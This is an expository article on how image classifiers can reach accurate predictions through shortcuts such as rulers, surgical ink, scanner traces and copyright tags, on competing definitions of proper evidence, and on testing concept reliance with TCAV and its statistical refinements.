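# Checking that an image classifier relies on the intended concept before trusting its predictions

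## Why correct predictions do not show that a network uses the right evidence

Image classification means assigning a label to a picture. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), whose layers apply learned filters across the image, have been one of the main tools for this since the early 2010s. People usually judge a CNN by its accuracy, meaning how often it correctly labels images that were not used in its training. But a network can be accurate by relying on something in the picture that has nothing to do with the task, and we can't tell from its accuracy alone whether it does.

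The running example is a CNN that labels photographs of skin lesions as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or benign. Dermatologists make the same judgement with a checklist called the ABCDE criteria: asymmetry, irregular border, uneven colour, large diameter and evolution over time. An irregular border is a concept, meaning a feature that people can name and recognise in images. *SketchXplain* (2026), which presents a way to explain classifiers through drawings, treats the criteria as well established and usable by lay people, though only after a fair amount of training.

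The photographs also contain hairs and ruler marks, the straight bars or ticks that give a reference for size. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026), a study of image defects in a public collection of lesion photographs, discusses both at length. Suppose the clinicians who took the training photographs included a ruler mainly when a lesion worried them. A ruler would then predict melanoma in those photographs, and a network could score well by detecting rulers. The ruler would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not proper evidence for it and may fail elsewhere. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Bissoto and colleagues found that classifiers trained on two lesion collections stayed accurate after the researchers removed the lesion itself from the pictures. A good part of the information those classifiers used therefore came from outside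 the lesion.

### Filters, layers and scores

To a computer an image is a grid of numbers, and a filter is a much smaller grid of weights. The network slides the filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative totals into zero:

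a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the pixel values under the filter, the w's are its weights, b is the constant and g is the non-linear function. A large value of a means the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge where dark meets light. The same weights apply at every position, so the filter detects its pattern wherever it appears in the image.

A layer holds many filters, and the numbers it produces for an image form a vector called its activations. The next layer does the same arithmetic on those activations, which lets later layers respond to combinations, such as corners built from edges and then larger shapes built from corners. At the end, the network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which a last formula turns into a probability. For a single yes-or-no label with logit z, the formula is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives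 a probability of 50 per cent, and a logit of 5 gives a probability above 99 per cent.

During training, developers supply images with their correct labels. An algorithm measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The error does not depend on which features of the image the network used. If detecting rulers reduces the error as much as detecting irregular borders does, training does not favor borders.

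### Test sets that share the shortcut

Developers normally split their images at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other. The test can detect memorisation, since a network that had only stored its training images would fail on new ones. But a network that uses a shortcut, such as identifying melanomas by the rulers beside them, would still pass, because a random split leaves rulers beside melanomas about equally often in both parts.

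In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images that kept this arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the researchers changed the positions. At least three rules fit the training images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test on images with the same arrangement can show which rule the network uses. The network was not a CNN, and a CNN's design would have kept it from using location in this way, so the experiment is evidence about test sets more than about CNNs.

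A distribution shift, a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is later given, can reveal which rule the network uses. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems with very different pneumonia rates. They scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Ranking the pooled X-rays only by the pneumonia rate of the hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861. A CNN trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on the pooled test set and 0.815 at a third hospital system, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on test images from each of the two original systems alone. Identifying the hospital doesn't help when all the images come from one system, so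 much of the 0.931 probably came from telling hospitals apart.

### Clever Hans and the horse photographs

Researchers often call this failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for trickery and reported in September 1904 that there was none. Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst concluded that Hans was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps neared the right number. Von Osten was unaware of these changes, so the commission had been right that nobody was cheating. The survey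 *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the term from animal psychology to machine learning, where it describes models that solve a task through unintended cues.

The best-known case in image classification involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs in twenty object classes. One was a CNN first trained on ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses small patches of the image into a statistical summary and separates the classes with a linear rule. The two scored almost the same on horses, with average precision (a ranking score out of 100) of 81.60 for the CNN and 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier.

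The researchers then computed heat maps, which mark the pixels or regions of an image that mattered to the prediction. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the class score. At each step it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed, until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the score. The CNN's large shares fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the lower left corner, where some photographs carried a source tag. The benchmark's pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, as *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes, and the horse pictures very often bore a copyright mark. About a fifth of them had it at the bottom or bottom left.

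Lapuschkin and colleagues checked this reading by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the CNN's output barely changed. The Fisher vector classifier also labelled a sports car a horse after they pasted the tag onto its picture. The tag had been in a widely used benchmark for almost a decade without anyone noticing. The tag cannot explain the Fisher vector classifier's whole score, since four fifths of the horse pictures lacked it. When the researchers clustered the heat maps, they found other strategies, including detecting the horse and rider or the wooden hurdles of show-jumping.

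The CNN also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the developers had padded images by repeating the border pixels, which produced smooth blue bands around aeroplanes. The network learned to use these bands as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers missed this when they inspected its heat maps by hand, but the clustering revealed it. Changing the style of padding strongly changed the network's output.

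### Chest X-rays in the pandemic

In 2020, several teams reported that CNNs could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks from a standard CNN design and examined what evidence the networks used.

The researchers assembled two datasets. They built Dataset I in the same way as the published systems' datasets, combining 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital with 408 images from an online collection. The online images were gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, and about three quarters came from COVID-19 patients. Because every positive image came from the online collection, almost any difference between the two sources, such as labelling, cropping or how patients stood, also predicted the diagnosis. Dataset II was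 meant to be cleaner. It contained 96,270 negative X-rays from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and 1,596 positive ones from hospitals in the same region. The researchers trained networks on each dataset, then tested them internally on unused images from the same dataset and externally on the other dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on Dataset I had an AUC of 0.992 internally and 0.76 externally, while those trained on Dataset II had 0.995 and 0.70. Relative to the chance level of 0.5, the first group lost nearly half of its performance at new hospitals and the second lost about three fifths. The second result surprised the researchers, who had expected data from one region to contain fewer shortcuts.

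A drop of this kind could have causes other than reliance on the wrong evidence. The networks may have been too complex, or "COVID-19" may have meant something different in the two datasets, since one relied largely on published images with visible disease and the other on laboratory tests. The drop persisted when the researchers tried simpler models, and also when they relabelled the Spanish images so that only those with signs visible to a radiologist counted as positive.

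Heat maps suggested which parts of the X-rays the network relied on. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, as one would hope, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, and the letters that radiographers place on the film to show left and right, whose style differed between the sources. The researchers then swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the negative image, the logit for COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raises the probability from about one in a million to about one half. In the positive image, it fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still gives a probability near 99 per cent. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. By the reported p-values, no random swap had as large an effect as the marker swap in the positive image, and only four did in the negative image. The experiment covers only one pair of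 X-rays, but it shows that the markers strongly influenced the output for that pair. They were not the only influence, since the probability for the positive image stayed near 99 per cent after the swap.

DeGrave and colleagues also concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This conclusion is less secure than the swap result because it rests partly on showing that CNNs can also recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, at hospitals they were not trained on. Shortcuts could therefore explain some of the performance that remains at external hospitals. This possibility matters whatever the exact share, because an external test would not reveal a cue that happens to hold at the next hospital as well. Such a cue would also fall outside Geirhos and colleagues' definition of shortcuts as rules that fail on data from a different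 distribution.

The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Allen School, University of Washington, 2021). In later work on X-ray data, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one popular open COVID-19 dataset, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) identifies shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models, and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help.

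### From heat maps to named concepts

In the horse and X-ray cases, the shortcut occupied its own region of the image, so a viewer could immediately tell the corner tag from the horse. Heat maps are less helpful when several properties share a region. Samek (2023), in *Concept-Level Explainable AI*, gives the example of a heat map that marks a person's teeth. The property relevant to the prediction might be laughing, or the colour or size of the teeth. A heat map that marks the edge of a skin lesion is similarly ambiguous, since the classifier could be using the edge's shape, its colour or any hairs lying across it.

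A concept-level explanation identifies which named concepts mattered to a prediction or a class. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) contrast heat-map methods, which give a relevance score to every part of the input, with concept-based methods such as TCAV, which measure how far the prediction depends on features that the user has defined. For the melanoma network, a concept-based method might show that irregular borders raise the melanoma score and rulers do not affect it. This is much closer to what a dermatologist wants to know than a heat map is. It is a further step to conclude that the network uses an intended concept, one that the people responsible for the task accept as proper evidence, and that its predictions can therefore be trusted.

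### The argument from a passed check to trust

That further step needs more than the result of the check. The full argument, with the irregular border as the concept, has five premises.

1. Relevance: the concept is proper evidence for the label. If irregular borders were a poor sign of melanoma, the network would be using bad evidence, and the check would have approved it.
2. Measurement: the test captures that concept. If the example images for "irregular border" also happen to be darker than the others, the test may have measured darkness.
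3. Use: the output depends on the concept. Information about borders can be present in a network's activations and still make no difference to the label.
4. Exclusivity: nothing improper also drives the output. A network that uses both borders and rulers passes a test for borders and still goes wrong when the rulers change.
5. Stability: the evidence stays accurate on the images the network will meet. A different camera or a different group of patients can make the same border a weaker sign of melanoma, or make the network worse at detecting it.

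Conclusion: the network's predictions deserve trust.

A concept-level test gives direct evidence about Use, and also about Measurement if its designers chose their example images well. Relevance is a question for dermatologists. Exclusivity concerns every improper feature the photographs might contain, including ones nobody has listed, and Stability depends on clinics whose photographs the developers may never have seen.

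## What makes a concept the intended evidence

The Relevance premise seems easy to establish for an irregular border because there are three separate reasons to accept it as evidence. Dermatologists use it, the disease produces it, and we would expect it to remain a warning sign at the next clinic. Many of the features that networks pick up meet only one or two of these criteria.

Researchers differ over what makes a correlation "spurious", the field's usual word for one that a model ought not to use. Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed 287 papers in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. About 44 per cent appealed to whether the correlation holds on new data, 36 per cent to its relevance to the task, 28 per cent to harm and 18 per cent to whether a human would use it (a paper could count more than once). Only 12 papers, or 4 per cent, used the causal definition that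 is standard in statistics.

### Three definitions of proper evidence

Under the expert definition, a concept is proper evidence if competent practitioners use it to make the same judgement. This definition is easy to apply to melanoma because the ABCDE checklist already exists. But it assumes that experts have already found every concept worth using. Bell and Wang point out that many developers want systems that outperform people, which is hard to reconcile with requiring those systems to use only the concepts people use.

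The causal definition depends on how the feature and the label come to be related. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, describes a spurious correlation as one that is coincidental or that arises because an outside variable affects both the feature and the label. Melanoma causes an irregular border, not the reverse, so a rule that admitted only causes of the label would exclude nearly every visible sign of disease. A usable definition must also admit effects of the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) has a parallel example in text, where a reviewer's opinion causes the words of the review. The paper treats that causal link as fixed across settings and lets the link between the label and the spurious feature vary.

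The stability definition asks only whether the concept keeps predicting the label when circumstances change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) illustrates it with a CNN that fails to recognise cows on sandy beaches. The shape of the animal is a stable property and the landscape is not. If C is the concept, Y the label, and e and e′ two environments such as two hospitals, C is stable when

P(Y | C) in e = P(Y | C) in e′

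The paper's training method therefore looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that this works only if the spurious correlation varies between those environments. If every clinic puts rulers beside worrying lesions, the method does not exclude the ruler as a feature.

A real sign can also fail to satisfy the equation. Suppose 80 per cent of melanomas and 20 per cent of benign lesions have irregular borders. In a specialist clinic where 30 per cent of lesions are melanomas, a lesion with an irregular border has a 63 per cent chance of being melanoma. In a screening programme where 2 per cent are melanomas, the chance is less than 8 per cent. P(Y | C) therefore differs between the two places, while P(C | Y), the frequency of the sign among melanomas, stays the same because the disease looks the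 same in both. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) treats stability of P(Y | C) and stability of P(C | Y) as different kinds of invariance, and anyone who relies on stability has to say which kind they mean.

Adebayo and colleagues planted artificial shortcuts in training images to see whether explanations would expose them. They define a spurious signal as input features that encode the label but have "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the task's data. Their example is a hospital tag on a hand X-ray, where the tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. This definition is close to the causal one, but it depends heavily on the word "meaningful", because hospital tags and scanners also leave their marks through some process. Adebayo and colleagues accept that deciding which connections are meaningful ultimately requires domain expertise.

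The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* starts its formal definition from a set of input features that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the label and a feature outside that set is spurious, and a shortcut arises when a model relies on one. The definition does not determine which features belong in the set. Water behind a bird is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat. The people responsible for the task therefore have to choose the intended concepts, and they might give the three definitions as reasons for their choice.

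### Causal is not the same as stable

A mechanism in the body tends to work the same way in every hospital, so the causal and stability definitions often agree. Bell and Wang's example of moonlight and tides shows how they can disagree. The phase of the moon governs both the brightness of the night and the tidal range. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in statistical terms, yet a model could predict tides from moonlight fairly well, year after year.

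Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models that used all available features with models restricted to causes of the outcome, on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. On every task, the models that used all features were more accurate, both in the original domain and in new ones. The restricted models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) argues in response that the relation between several causal features and the outcome had changed across domains, while some non-causal features had stayed stable. Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to hidden factors that affect both the features and the outcome. When such a factor differs between domains, a non-causal feature that tracks it can improve predictions.

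*CAFE* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Its system builds features using approximate causal structure, and under artificial shifts its performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. Those shifts were designed to leave the causal mechanisms intact, which favours causal features, but the system also kept 91 to 95 per cent of its performance on real data from other American states and years.

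These experiments used tabular data, not images, and Nastl and Hardt's sets of causal features excluded effects of the outcome, although most signs of disease are effects of the disease. The results therefore can't tell us whether a network should use borders, but they are good evidence against assuming that causal features must be stable or that stable features must be causal.

### A surgeon's ink

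Surgeons sometimes mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports how this ink affected a CNN already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles, with and without the ink. The ink raised the number of melanomas the CNN caught from 22 to 23, and the number of moles it wrongly flagged from 17 to 58. Cropping the ink out of the pictures reduced the false alarms to 3. The researchers suspect that markings had been more common on melanomas in the training images.

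A causal connection to the disease is not enough to make a concept the intended evidence. Melanoma changes the skin, which can make a surgeon suspicious enough to mark the lesion with ink, and a doctor who saw the mark could reasonably infer that a colleague was worried. But ink is not on any dermatologist's checklist, and a stronger reason to exclude it is that its link to melanoma is unstable. The mark predicts melanoma only while surgeons mark suspicious lesions and leave the others alone. In the experiment every lesion was marked, so the ink carried no information. Even at a clinic where the habit never changed, a network that used ink would be a poor second opinion because it would partly repeat the surgeon's judgment.

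How much surgical ink in a photograph matters depends on the task. In *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, researchers kept photographs with surgical markings. They thought the ink was probably less of a problem because all their lesions were melanomas that needed excision, but they conceded that surgeons might have outlined the more suspicious ones.

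### Scanners and hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, about 3 per cent of them with a fracture. Their CNN detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The scanner model was also predictable from the images, with an AUC of 1.00. A model using only hospital records, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, predicted fractures better than the CNN, with an AUC of 0.89.

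The researchers then built test sets in which patients' records could not help identify fractures. For each of 207 X-rays with a fracture, they chose X-rays without one from patients whose records were as similar as possible, and they made the matching stricter step by step.

| How the researchers chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC of the CNN |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
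| Matched on all patient variables, including body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52 is indistinguishable from guessing, so the CNN had apparently learned very little about fractures themselves. Its design may be part of the reason, because the researchers shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised each in ten numbers, which could easily have lost a fine crack. The model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. A network by Gale and colleagues, which zoomed in on the hip joint at higher resolution, kept an AUC of 0.99 after the same kind of matching, though there were fewer variables to match on.

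The make of the scanner can help predict fractures because hospitals send different patients to different machines. This link could last for years in one hospital, though radiologists do not use it to diagnose fractures. Badgeley and colleagues argue that whether a network should rely on such information depends on how the network is used. In their view, a network that works entirely alone can benefit from it, whether or not anyone knows. But when a network advises a radiologist, the radiologist already knows that the patient is old and has had a fall, and counts these facts twice if the network's score also reflects them. In a simulation, combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

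That loss is small, and the argument about double counting is sound whatever the loss's size. But accepting the reliance in networks that work alone seems too generous. It is justified only while the hospital keeps the same machines and the same way of assigning patients to them, and someone has to know about the reliance to notice when a change in either one matters.

### The bat, the player and the glove

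In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) imagine a network that identifies a baseball bat from the hitter and the glove. They distinguish networks that rely fully on such features from those that rely on them conditionally, for example by using the glove if a hitter is present and the bat itself otherwise.

The expert definition gives an unclear answer here because people use context too. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to an object in its expected surroundings, but that their judgements suffer much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. Under the causal definition, the player is improper evidence for the bat, because a baseball game causes both to be present. Under the stability definition, the player is good evidence in sports photographs but useless in a shop's catalogue.

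The choice of labels also affects which concepts count as intended evidence. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding a tench, a kind of fish. ImageNet has a class for "tench" but none for "angler", so the man counts as irrelevant background even though he is part of what the picture shows. For a picture library that wants to find baseball scenes, a player and glove are proper evidence, but if the library wants to know whether a bat is visible, they are at most a permitted aid when something hides part of the bat.

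### The cost of removing a spurious feature

Removing a spurious feature can make a model worse even when the feature adds no information, as Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. In their simplest case, two proper features determine the target exactly, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The single training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Among the weights that fit this example, training picks those with the smallest sum of squares.

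Without the spurious feature s, the model predicts ŷ = 2z₁, which ignores z₂. With s, it predicts ŷ = z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. The correct weight on z₂ is 2, so the model with s is much closer to the truth if α is 1.5, but worse than the model without s if α is −2. The training data contain no information about z₂, so the weight α comes only from how s happens to depend on z₂.

Khani and Liang found a similar pattern in photographs of celebrities. They trained a small network on 1,000 labelled pictures to classify whether a person wore lipstick, with and without a spurious feature, which was a separate yes-or-no input for earrings.

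| Person in the photograph | Share of pictures | Accuracy with earrings entry | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earrings entry lowered overall accuracy by one point, but accuracy fell by almost eleven points for people with both lipstick and earrings and rose by nearly twenty-six for people with earrings alone. Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. For example, removing an entry for hair colour made the network slightly more sensitive to the earrings entry.

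Accuracy on the present data is not the only aim. Khani and Liang also used a stricter measure, which counted a prediction as correct only if it stayed correct whichever earrings entry the network received. By that measure, the network with the entry fell from 83.5 to 66.7 per cent, while the network without it stayed at 82.5 per cent. If the fashion for wearing the two together might change, removing the entry is worth losing one percentage point of accuracy. Preventing harm can justify removing a feature even where the correlation will not change. Bell and Wang observe that online abuse often targets minorities, so the mention of a minority group does predict a toxic comment, but a filter that relied on this would delete innocent remarks about those groups.

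The loss is also partly avoidable. Khani and Liang used the network with the earrings entry to label 50,000 more pictures, then trained a network without the entry on those labels as well, and it reached 83.2 per cent. The experiment is limited because they removed only the explicit entry for earrings, and the photographs still showed any earrings in view. Removing an entry is easier than removing a ruler or ink from the images given to a CNN.

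### Signs that experts have not named

Under the expert definition, if a network found a real sign of melanoma that no dermatologist had described, the sign would count as improper evidence. Geirhos and colleagues remark that in medicine we may want to improve on human performance, so agreement with human decision rules is not always the goal. A reviewer who rejected a feature for being unfamiliar could discard a discovery, and such discoveries are part of the reason for using a network.

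Most unfamiliar features will probably turn out not to be new signs of disease, and accuracy on the original data can't show which ones are. Matching patients, as Badgeley and colleagues did, is a better test. If the feature still predicts melanoma among patients with the same age, clinic and camera, those variables don't explain the association. The label should come from a biopsy or the later course of the disease, since a network trained on doctors' opinions may only have learned what makes doctors suspicious. If the feature lies in the skin, cropping away the surroundings should leave the prediction intact, and altering the suspected feature should change it. Pathologists might also find a change in the tissue that explains what the network detects.

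None of this is conclusive alone. Matching covers only recorded variables, and it can hide a real sign closely tied to one of them, such as an age-related skin change. Until the evidence settles whether a feature is a real sign, it is best described as "unexplained", and a network that depends on it has not yet met the Relevance premise.

### What to write down before a test

Bell and Wang found that researchers who require correlations to generalise seldom say which data they should generalise to. No correlation holds under every possible change, so the requirement means little unless the data are specified. The people responsible for the melanoma network should therefore settle three things in writing before they run a concept test, so that the result doesn't influence the standard.

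The concept needs a description that lets two dermatologists mostly agree when they apply it to the same photograph. For example, "irregular border" might mean notches or abrupt breaks in the lesion's outline, with a rule for lesions that run off the edge of the picture.

Permitted proxies are features that the network may use in place of the concept or alongside it. A sudden change of colour at the lesion's edge might be acceptable as a sign of the border, but ink, rulers and traces of the camera would not be. Signs of the patient's age need an explicit decision, because age is a real risk factor but the doctor already knows it.

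The conditions of use should specify the cameras, clinics and patient groups, the expected share of melanomas, and whether the network decides alone or advises a doctor. A team that approved the network for sorting referrals at a specialist clinic would need to decide again before using it to screen the general public.

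## Testing whether a network responds to a named concept

A network works only with numbers, so it can't apply a written definition of "irregular border" as a dermatologist can. Instead, the concept is usually defined for the network with example images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). TCAV leaves the trained network unchanged and can test concepts that aren't among the network's labels. Whether the test satisfies the Measurement premise, and so captures the concept its user named, depends on the example images and how the method uses them.

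### From example images to a direction

The user first collects a probe set of images that show the concept and other images for contrast, usually random ones. Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 concept images from a search engine. The user then picks one layer of the network, runs every image through it and records the activations. If the layer produced two numbers per image, each image would be a point on a plane. A real layer produces thousands of numbers, so each image is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

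A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of points. It looks for a vector v and a constant b such that

v · a + b > 0

for the concept images and not for the others. Here a is an image's activations, and the dot product v · a multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The boundary between the groups consists of the points where v · a + b is exactly zero. For any two points a and a′ on the boundary, v · (a − a′) = 0, so v is at right angles to the boundary. It points towards the concept images. Scaled to length 1, v is the concept activation vector (CAV).

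The classifier's accuracy on images it was not trained on indicates whether the layer encodes the concept. Kim and colleagues found that CAVs for colours were accurate at every layer, while those for objects and people became more accurate in later layers. But a network can encode a concept without using it, so TCAV has a second stage that tests whether the network uses the concept.

### From a direction to a score

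The second stage asks whether the class logit would rise if an image's activations moved slightly in the direction of the CAV. Let h be the part of the network that turns the chosen layer's activations into the logit. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept is the directional derivative

S = lim (ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the logit changes as each activation increases.

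In a layer with two activations, the CAV might be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the gradient of the melanoma logit for one photograph of a melanoma is (2, −1), a small step of length ε along the CAV adds 0.6ε to the first activation and 0.8ε to the second. The logit then changes by 2 × 0.6ε − 1 × 0.8ε = 0.4ε, and dividing by ε gives a sensitivity of 0.4. For a second photograph with the gradient (−1, 0.5), the sensitivity is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the same step would lower the logit. The gradients differ because the later layers are nonlinear, so the effect of a step depends on where it starts.

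The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with a positive sensitivity. The images used for this count are the audit set. Here it has five photographs:

| Melanoma photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | Yes |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | No |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | Yes |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.05) | 0.02 | Yes |
| 5 | (−3, 1) | −1.0 | No |

Three of the five are positive, so the score is 0.6. A score near 1 means the concept raises the logit for almost every image. A score near 0 usually means the concept lowers the logit for almost every image, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

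Kim and colleagues applied the method to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results were expected, such as the strong influence of red on "fire engine" and of stripes on "zebra". Others revealed biases, such as the high relevance of the concept "female" to "apron". Images of arms mattered more to "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier pictures of dumbbells generated from a network, which showed an arm attached.

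### Small effects and linear layers

The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so photograph 4 counts as much as photograph 3, although its sensitivity is seventy times smaller. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.02 in every photograph would score 1, while one with large positive sensitivities in six photographs out of ten and slightly negative ones in the rest would score only 0.6, even though it mattered far more. A score of 1 for irregular borders therefore does not show that borders matter a great deal. Kim and colleagues point out this limitation and say that one could use a measure of magnitude instead.

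Another problem is that the score for one CAV can only be 0 or 1 when only a linear layer lies between the chosen activations and the logit. The logit is then w · a + c for fixed weights w and a constant c, so its gradient is w and the sensitivity w · v is the same for every image. Because the sensitivity doesn't depend on the image, *TextCAVs* (2024), which builds concept vectors from written descriptions, can compute it at the last layer before the output without any images of the class.

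*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) found that scores from its own variant of TCAV became more extreme in layers closer to the output, and explained this by the rest of the network becoming closer to linear. Kim and colleagues observed that a concept for race had a stronger signal for "ping-pong ball" in later layers, and they regard scores there as a sign of more direct influence. Some of that increase may instead come from the later layers being nearly linear. Averaging over many CAVs can still produce a score of 0.8 just before the output, but this would mean that four fifths of the CAVs had a positive sensitivity and would not measure differences between images.

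Pfau and colleagues propose a variant that moves the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and records the change in the class probability, which keeps the size of the effect for each image. They tested it on microscope images of lymph nodes, having raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue in the training images so that the network could use contrast as a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3 per cent and measured how much the output changed. At one early layer, their variant put pairs of images in the right order of sensitivity 92 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the derivative that TCAV uses. At three later layers, the variant was right 83 to 91 per cent of the time and the derivative 68 to 70 per cent. TCAV was designed to describe whole classes, so this is a harder test than its usual one, but it shows that the derivative at a point can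 be a poor predictor of how the output changes when the image does.

### Ruling out chance

A linear classifier will find some direction even if the "concept" images are chosen at random. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. For example, this test ruled out a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra" at one layer of GoogLeNet.

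The test seems much too easy to pass. Pfau and colleagues tried it on pairs that they expected to be unrelated, colours with "apron" and textures with "great white shark", and found a significant effect at every layer they tested. GoogLeNet may use texture to identify sharks, so some of these results could be real. But a negligible effect can also pass the test if there are enough runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 would be more than four standard errors from 0.5.

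Pfau and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. The test shuffles the labels that mark which images show the concept, trains a vector on the shuffled labels, and repeats this to find the scores that meaningless directions produce. A real concept should score more extremely than nearly all of these directions. For textures and sharks, the test reduced the share of significant results from 100 to 60 per cent with TCAV's own sensitivity measure, and to 13 per cent with their variant of it. After a correction for the number of tests, the variant produced no significant results.

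Even when an effect is real, its TCAV score can vary between runs. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved under mild assumptions that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and confirmed this in experiments on images, text and tables. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to images with sensitivities close to zero, where even a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign. They therefore recommend dividing the random images among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls in inverse proportion to the number of runs.

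Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with dividing up the images. They would train one CAV on all of them and replace each yes-or-no vote with

Φ(S / τ)

where τ is the standard deviation of that image's sensitivity due to uncertainty in the CAV, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5, and one far above its uncertainty counts as almost 1. In their mathematical model, a version tuned to match the average of the multi-run score has about a third less variance. The argument for using all the images at once is convincing if one is willing to change the score. For the original score, Wenkmann and Garreau's advice still stands.

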